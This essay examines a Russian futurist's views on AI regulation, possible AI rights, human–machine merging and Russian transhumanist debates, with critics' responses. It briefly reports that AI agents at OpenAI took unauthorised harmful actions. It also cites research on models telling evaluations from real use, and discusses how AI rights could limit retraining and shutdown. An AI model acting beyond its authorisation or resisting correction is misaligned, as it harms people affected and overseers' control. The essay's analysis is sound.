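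His reason, in Life.ru's account, was that people can use a trained neural network almost anywhere in the world if they have enough computing power, so old-style rules would be very easy to evade. He has a point, because a trained model is a file, and anyone who steals or downloads it can copy it, which nobody can do with plutonium. But his argument applies mainly after training. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could find those buildings, so an international body might control who trains the most powerful models even if it couldn't track every copy afterwards.

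He also worried that strict limits like those on nuclear technology could hold back promising work. He thinks the main danger is people using AI to commit cybercrime more easily and perhaps to develop dangerous biological and chemical substances. Gates largely agrees. A week later, the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva reported that Gates had told NBC that no weapon had ever been as powerful as ill-intentioned people with the newest AI tools. But Gates concluded that the industry couldn't regulate itself and urged American lawmakers to require safety measures and monitoring by law enforcement.

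Bad intentions are only part of the problem. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR found that AI agents at OpenAI had taken harmful actions nobody had authorised. OpenAI has also published findings on the incident.

Kuznetsov also worried that large technology companies would bend the rules in their favour. An organisation officially responsible for safety might restrict small developers and protect the market leaders. In the 2018 interview, he said something similar had happened in Russia, where big companies had realised that innovation might threaten their business and had raised barriers that pushed new entrepreneurs to leave the country.

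Economists have studied this problem since at least 1971, when George Stigler argued that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Regulation can also favor large companies without any lobbying. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and the market became 17% more concentrated. Websites mostly dropped the smaller suppliers, and Google's share grew. This supports Kuznetsov's warning, but it is more a reason to draft rules carefully than to have none. Lawmakers could, for instance, apply the heaviest duties only to companies that train the largest models.

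### When a tool becomes a subject

All these rules treat AI as a dangerous tool, and Kuznetsov thinks that is appropriate for now. While AI remains a tool, he told *Vokrug Sveta*, the issue is safety and control, not its rights. He expects attitudes to change if AI gains memory, goals of its own, awareness of its position and the ability to make decisions. By the 22nd century, he suggests, trying to keep such a system classed as a thing forever might look as archaic as the ancient practice of treating some people as property.

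He doesn't think AI would have to rebel for this to happen. People would come to see how much had changed and have to draw new lines between a tool, a subject (a being with its own standpoint) and a new kind of intelligent being. This idea extends his claim that contact between peoples gradually widened who counted as human.

Current AI systems meet some of his conditions in a weak sense. Chatbots can remember their users between conversations, and agents make many decisions during a job, although a person usually sets the goal. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues tested whether AI models could tell an evaluation from ordinary use, which is one kind of awareness of their situation. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

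But a system might do all this without feeling anything, and feeling isn't on Kuznetsov's list. Many philosophers would put it first, because it isn't obvious that an owner can wrong a being that can't suffer or enjoy anything. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues assessed AI systems against the requirements for consciousness in leading scientific theories. They judged that no existing system was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one.

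This complicates the comparison with slavery. Slaves were conscious, and their owners had every reason to know it, but people don't know whether AI is conscious. People can also choose whether to create the problem at all. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in 2010 that people decide what robots will want, and so should avoid building robots to which they would owe anything. Kuznetsov says only what may follow *if* AI gains goals and awareness, so he could accept her advice, but following it would take a lot of restraint from companies that are competing to build more independent agents.

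This view is in some tension with the September comments, in which the danger was people. An AI system with its own goals could be dangerous whoever owned it, and Kuznetsov thinks people may one day be wrong to own such a system. Engineers keep AI under control partly by monitoring it, retraining it and shutting it down, and a society that gave AI rights would have to decide which of these it could still do. It could still keep some control, since courts can lock up dangerous people even though they have rights. But retraining would be much harder to justify, because it can change a system's goals, and courts aren't allowed to do that to prisoners.

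### Is merging the way through?

Kuznetsov presents merging with AI as one change among several, not as the way through the singularity. By contrast, Kurzweil expects people to keep up with AI by joining their brains to it, and Elon Musk, who co-founded Neuralink, has argued since at least 2017 that people may need a fast brain interface to avoid becoming irrelevant. They reason that if machines keep getting more intelligent and people don't, people will lose control of events unless they become part machine.

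That argument depends on a race between human and machine intelligence, but Kuznetsov doesn't describe the transition as a race. He told *Vokrug Sveta* that three basic features of life would change: its length, the structure of society and the division of labour between people and machines. Dividing labour this way implies that people and machines remain separate. Even when the interviewer brought up brain–computer interfaces, Kuznetsov didn't say that people would need to become cyborgs to cope with AI.

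His timetable would make merging a poor way to get society through the transition anyway. Even if the number of Neuralink trial participants, now 21, doubled every year for 15 years, there would be only about 690,000, or fewer than one person in 10,000. Everyone else would still need jobs, courts and schools that worked in a world with powerful AI. Cyborgs might help to build these if, as he expects, they find it easier to understand people from other countries, but that is a much smaller role than Kurzweil and Musk have in mind for them.

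## How have Russian audiences and critics responded to such ideas?

No critic appears to have replied in print to Kuznetsov by name, and *Vokrug Sveta* published his fullest interview only on 28 November 2026. But Russians have argued about the same ideas for more than twenty years, mostly in response to people with much bolder plans than his, so only some of their objections apply to him.

Roman Markelov (2026), a journalist at the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, wrote in *Журналист Маркелов - о том, что скрывается за идеями о бессмертии* ("What lies behind ideas about immortality") that articles about immortality reliably attract readers, and that even economic forums now hold sessions on long life. He added that people soon forget what they read because everyday life distracts them from thoughts of death.

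### Immortality by 2045

The most ambitious Russian supporters want to abolish death. The Russian Transhumanist Movement grew out of Bessmertie.ru ("immortality"), a website that Dmitry Ryazanov set up in late 2000. The movement's projects include mapping the causes of ageing and preventing global catastrophes, and it has worked on vOICe, a system that turns images into sound for blind people.

In *Какое будущее ждет человечество?* ("What future awaits humanity?"), the philosopher Alexander Nikiforov (2021) lists the deadlines of Dmitry Itskov's Russia 2045 project, founded in February 2011. The project's aim was to create an artificial copy of the human body by 2020, one that could house a transplanted brain by 2025, and one that could receive a person's consciousness by 2035. By 2045 the body would be a hologram. The 2025 deadline has passed, and nobody has put a human brain into an artificial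 body.

Kuznetsov is far more cautious. In his forecasts, the cyborg keeps its own brain and the elf eventually dies, and he gives no date for either. He also disagrees with some of the project's supporters about whether people need to change. The philosopher David Dubrovsky, who backed it, argued that human biology drives overconsumption and aggression, and that civilisation is heading for ruin unless people get different bodies. Kuznetsov expects human nature to last, which would be very bad news if Dubrovsky is right.

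In Realnoe Vremya's *Futurologist Medvedev about cryonics, immortality and pandemic*, Danila Medvedev, a member of the Russian Transhumanist Movement's coordinating council, supports cryonics, cyborgisation and immortality, and says that he froze his grandmother's brain to preserve her identity. Yet he calls the transhumanist picture of the future, with its immortals and nanorobots, "sheer mythology", and tries to combine it with a gloomier model in which natural resources run out. He also admits that, around the turn of the century, transhumanists wrongly thought the trends they saw were unstoppable.

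One of Medvedev's examples is an American artificial heart. He says regulators let its developers test it on only ten calves, so they missed faults that then appeared in twelve human patients. Kuznetsov also thinks that institutions hold technology back, but he treats delay as a normal part of how societies absorb new tools. Medvedev warns that slow development will end in collapse, and he wants a campaign for cryonics like the one that brought clean water and antiseptics to nineteenth-century Europe.

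Cryonics depends on stable institutions more than most technologies do, since somebody has to keep the bodies cold for decades or centuries. In 2021, during a dispute over control of the Russian company KrioRus, police stopped lorries that were taking tanks of frozen bodies away from its storage facility.

### Would a cyborg still love anyone?

Nikiforov thinks the 2045 project would kill humanity by replacing it. He doubts that consciousness can move to another carrier, because he considers it a function of the brain, and he complains that transhumanists write as if they had settled the matter. His main objection is to what would be left if they succeeded. A post-human without sex or children would have no romantic love or family ties. It would feel no pain, so it could not feel compassion, and it would need nobody, so it would have no friends. Only the ability to reason would remain. Poetry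 and music would disappear too, because the feelings behind them come from the body.

This prospect predates Kuznetsov. *Трансгуманизм, наука и лженаука* ("Transhumanism, science and pseudoscience"), Sophia Tikhonova's 2021 history of the movement, describes the ideas of FM-2030, an early transhumanist born Fereidoun Esfandiary. He looked forward to the end of jealousy, love and fear, which he regarded as primitive "survival emotions", and expected family and marriage to disappear too.

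The link between pain and compassion is weaker than Nikiforov assumes. In 2006, Nicolas Danziger and colleagues studied twelve people who had never been able to feel physical pain. They could judge other people's pain from their faces about as well as anyone else, but underestimated it when they read about an injury and had no face or voice to go by. So a person can recognise suffering without having felt that kind of pain, although these patients had lived ordinary human lives and could draw on other troubles.

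Kuznetsov's claim that old motives will persist answers this objection for the beings he describes. Both an elf and a cyborg whose implant only helps it remember and look things up have bodies and can have children. Nikiforov's argument gives Kuznetsov some support, because if motives come from the body, people who keep their bodies should keep their motives. By the same reasoning, a mind that moved into a machine might lose them, and Kuznetsov's historical examples don't show otherwise, since they all involve people with human bodies.

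### Lagging behind on purpose

Vladimir Kutyrev (2017), a philosopher from Nizhny Novgorod, objected to much milder changes. In *Отдадим труд машинам... Что будет с человеком?* ("Let us give work to the machines... What will happen to people?"), he started from the theory that labour turned apes into humans. He argued that if machines take over first physical work, then thinking and finally creative work, people will have nothing left to do but consume. He called the result a paradise for parasites. In his view, parasites have no goals of their own and so can't create anything, and the promise that free time will make everyone an artist is false.

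He didn't expect even this paradise to last. People who no longer direct the system would become material for it, joining their brains to the network and exchanging electrical signals instead of words and meanings. He also asked what would make someone the same person if they altered themselves as often as technology changed.

Kutyrev's remedy was "anthropoconservatism", the idea that people should not let the world change faster than they can adapt to it. His motto for survival was "backwardness, backwardness and once more backwardness", with a pun on the Russian verb for "to remain". Kuznetsov takes almost the opposite view, and spent much of his 2018 interview with Platforma complaining about Russia's backwardness. Both men think societies adapt slowly. Kutyrev therefore wanted to slow the technology down, whereas Kuznetsov expects people to adapt after it arrives.

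Kuznetsov has a reply to the charge of parasitism, since he thinks people care more about creativity and recognition once they have met their basic needs. There is evidence for both sides. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the Austrian village of Marienthal after its textile mill closed around 1930, and found that the villagers read less even though they had far more free time. Library loans fell by about half in two years, although the library had stopped charging for them. But the villagers were also poor and hadn't chosen to stop working. David Cesarini and colleagues reported in 2017 that Swedish lottery winners earned only about 11,000 kronor less a year for every million they had won, so most people evidently want to keep working when they need the money less.

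But those winners still had useful jobs to go to. Kutyrev was describing a world in which machines do everything better and also set the goals. People there might still long for recognition, as Kuznetsov predicts, but have no way to earn it. His claim about motives doesn't solve that problem and may even make the outcome sadder, because people who no longer wanted recognition wouldn't miss it.

### The Orthodox objection

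The *Basis of the Social Concept*, which the bishops of the Russian Orthodox Church adopted in 2000, accepts genetic treatment of disease but says the aim must not be to "improve" the human race artificially and intrude on God's plan for it. This resembles the usual distinction between treatment and enhancement. By the same reasoning, the Church would probably accept an implant that restores a patient's speech but be much less willing to accept one that gives a healthy person a better memory.

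Many people who aren't Orthodox make a similar distinction. The Pew Research Center surveyed 20 countries and territories, including Russia, in 2019 and 2020. A median of 70% thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease, but only 14% thought it appropriate to make the baby more intelligent. These medians cover all 20 places, so Russian opinion may differ.

The Church's rule reflects the Orthodox belief that God will overcome death through resurrection, and that people become better through grace, prayer and effort. In this view, a longer life doesn't make anyone less proud or greedy. Tikhonova cites a similar complaint from the scholar I. N. Kalanchina, who calls transhumanism an anti-utopia that lacks "intense spiritual labour" and can't transfigure spirit or flesh. In a 2018 book that Nikiforov discusses, Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Church, blames society's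 troubles on moral decline and recommends a return to Christian ethics.

Kuznetsov can tell the Church that he doesn't expect a new kind of being. But if human nature stays the same, so do its vices, and an elf who lived for five centuries would have longer to act on them. A believer could accept his whole forecast and still conclude that technology does nothing about the most important problem. Kuznetsov came fairly close to this view himself in 2018, when he called for an "ethical initiative".

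Russian religious thought has also inspired immortalists. Nikolai Fedorov, a devout nineteenth-century librarian, taught that humanity's common task was to use science to resurrect all its ancestors. He helped to found Russian cosmism, a tradition that gives humanity a role in transforming nature and space. In his paper on the cybernetic substrate, Itskov claims Fedorov and the other cosmists as forerunners of the 2045 project. In *Технотронный человек* ("Technotronic man"), Ableev and Kuzminskaya (2026) use the same tradition to argue against transhumanism, which they call a dead end in human development. Both sides can find support in Fedorov's writings. He wanted science to defeat death, but he saw this as a duty that children owed to their parents, which a rich man who bought immortality only for himself would not have fulfilled.

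### Endless consumption

Markelov thinks neither medicine nor mind uploading will make people immortal. Medicine hasn't got beyond laboratory experiments, he writes, and uploading the mind to a computer would yield only a "pirate copy" of a long and happy life. To show that medicine is failing, he cites Bryan Johnson, the American entrepreneur who has made a public show of his fight against ageing. Johnson once received plasma from his son, a treatment he gave up in 2023 after seeing no benefit, and he recently announced that he had autoimmune gastritis, in which the body attacks its own stomach. But one man's illness is very weak evidence about whether scientists can slow ageing.

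He thinks most people who want to live forever imagine endless consumption, whether of food, television series or relationships, along with permanent youth. Loskutov (2025) makes a related Marxist argument in *Трансгуманизм против гуманизма* ("Transhumanism against humanism"). He traces transhumanism to commodity fetishism, Marx's term for the way relations between people come to look like relations between the things they trade, and calls it a utopian and largely irresponsible reaction to a real crisis.

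Itskov's movement agrees about consumption. Its manifesto complains that most people care mainly about their own comfort, and offers the conquest of death as a higher purpose. Kuznetsov is more hopeful about ordinary people, and if he is right, those who live for centuries might eventually tire of television series.

Markelov also fears that some immortals would decide history should follow the plans of a chosen few, causing upheavals for everyone else far worse than past revolutions. Kuznetsov's claim that human nature stays constant supports this fear, because the desire for power is an old motive too. Elves might be more responsible, as Kuznetsov expects, but rulers with centuries ahead of them would also have more reason to hold on to power. A society with elves would need term limits and inheritance laws that worked over centuries, and if human nature doesn't change, there is good reason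 to write them early.

### Suspicion of the West

Other critics worry about who will control the technology. In September 2015 Mikhail Kovalchuk, head of the Kurchatov Institute, a state centre for nuclear research, told the upper house of the Russian parliament that science could now create a subspecies of "service people" with limited self-awareness, controlled reproduction and a diet of cheap food. He offered no evidence that anyone was close to doing this. Still, his warning is relevant to Kuznetsov, who predicts what people will be like if they acquire new abilities but doesn't say what would protect their motives from a government or company that set out to change them.

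Dmitry Melyoshin (2026) makes the case more conspiratorially in the nationalist newspaper *Zavtra*. *О роботах через призму трансгуманизма* ("Robots through the prism of transhumanism") presents the merging of people and machines as a Western project. He points to American military funding for robotics and to donations that the financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein arranged for the MIT Media Lab. He even finds it notable that the lab opened in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. Epstein's money was a scandal for MIT, but it has no bearing on whether a brain implant would change what its owner wants.

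Melyoshin's argument is stronger when he turns to failed predictions. He recalls that Hugh Herr, who builds bionic limbs at MIT, said in 2018 that people would soon have new bodies that erased the line between the natural and the artificial, which has not happened. Kuznetsov's years as an ambassador for an American organisation, Singularity University, could easily make him a target for this kind of article, although he shares the doubts about sudden change.

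### A kinder reading

Tikhonova says transhumanism has a firmly bad reputation among Russian philosophers, and thinks they have been partly unfair to it. They usually criticise the short, simplified manifestos of transhumanist societies and neglect the more careful philosophical work, most of which is in English. She reads the movement as an attempt to recover the Enlightenment's faith in reason after postmodern thinkers had mocked it for decades. She thinks it is still about human beings and their freedom to find happiness.

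She concedes that the line between science and pseudoscience in transhumanist writing is hard to see, and that after more than half a century the revival of frozen people remains entirely hypothetical. But she also shows that the movement has changed. The early optimists hoped for cryonics and space travel, radical libertarians followed them in the late 1980s, and some writers of the later 1990s wanted a complete break with humanity. In this century the mainstream has become milder and has drawn more on bioethics. Kuznetsov's idea of enhanced but recognisable people would fit best into this recent phase, whereas Nikiforov and Kutyrev were attacking something closer to the break with humanity.

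Philosophers still disagree about transhumanism. The late Boris Yudin, a leading Russian bioethicist, disputed Kutyrev's view that it is simply the negation of humanism, and looked for some continuity between the two. In 2025 Vladislav Lektorsky defended humanism against three versions of transhumanism in *Гуманизм против трансгуманизма* ("Humanism against transhumanism"). Gubanov and Cheremnykh (2025) argued in *Анализ некоторых критических оценок трансгуманизма* ("An analysis of some critical assessments of transhumanism") that conservative critics had no good grounds for refusing to change human nature.

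Psychologists have contributed much less, though Kuznetsov's main claim is about psychology. In notes for a talk on the psychology of transhumanism (2021) at the Russian Academy of Sciences' Institute of Psychology, A. N. Lebedev said he could not find one major Russian psychological work that examined the subject from several sides. Researchers could start with a modest study, asking patients what they most want from life, once before they receive a brain implant and again every few years afterwards.
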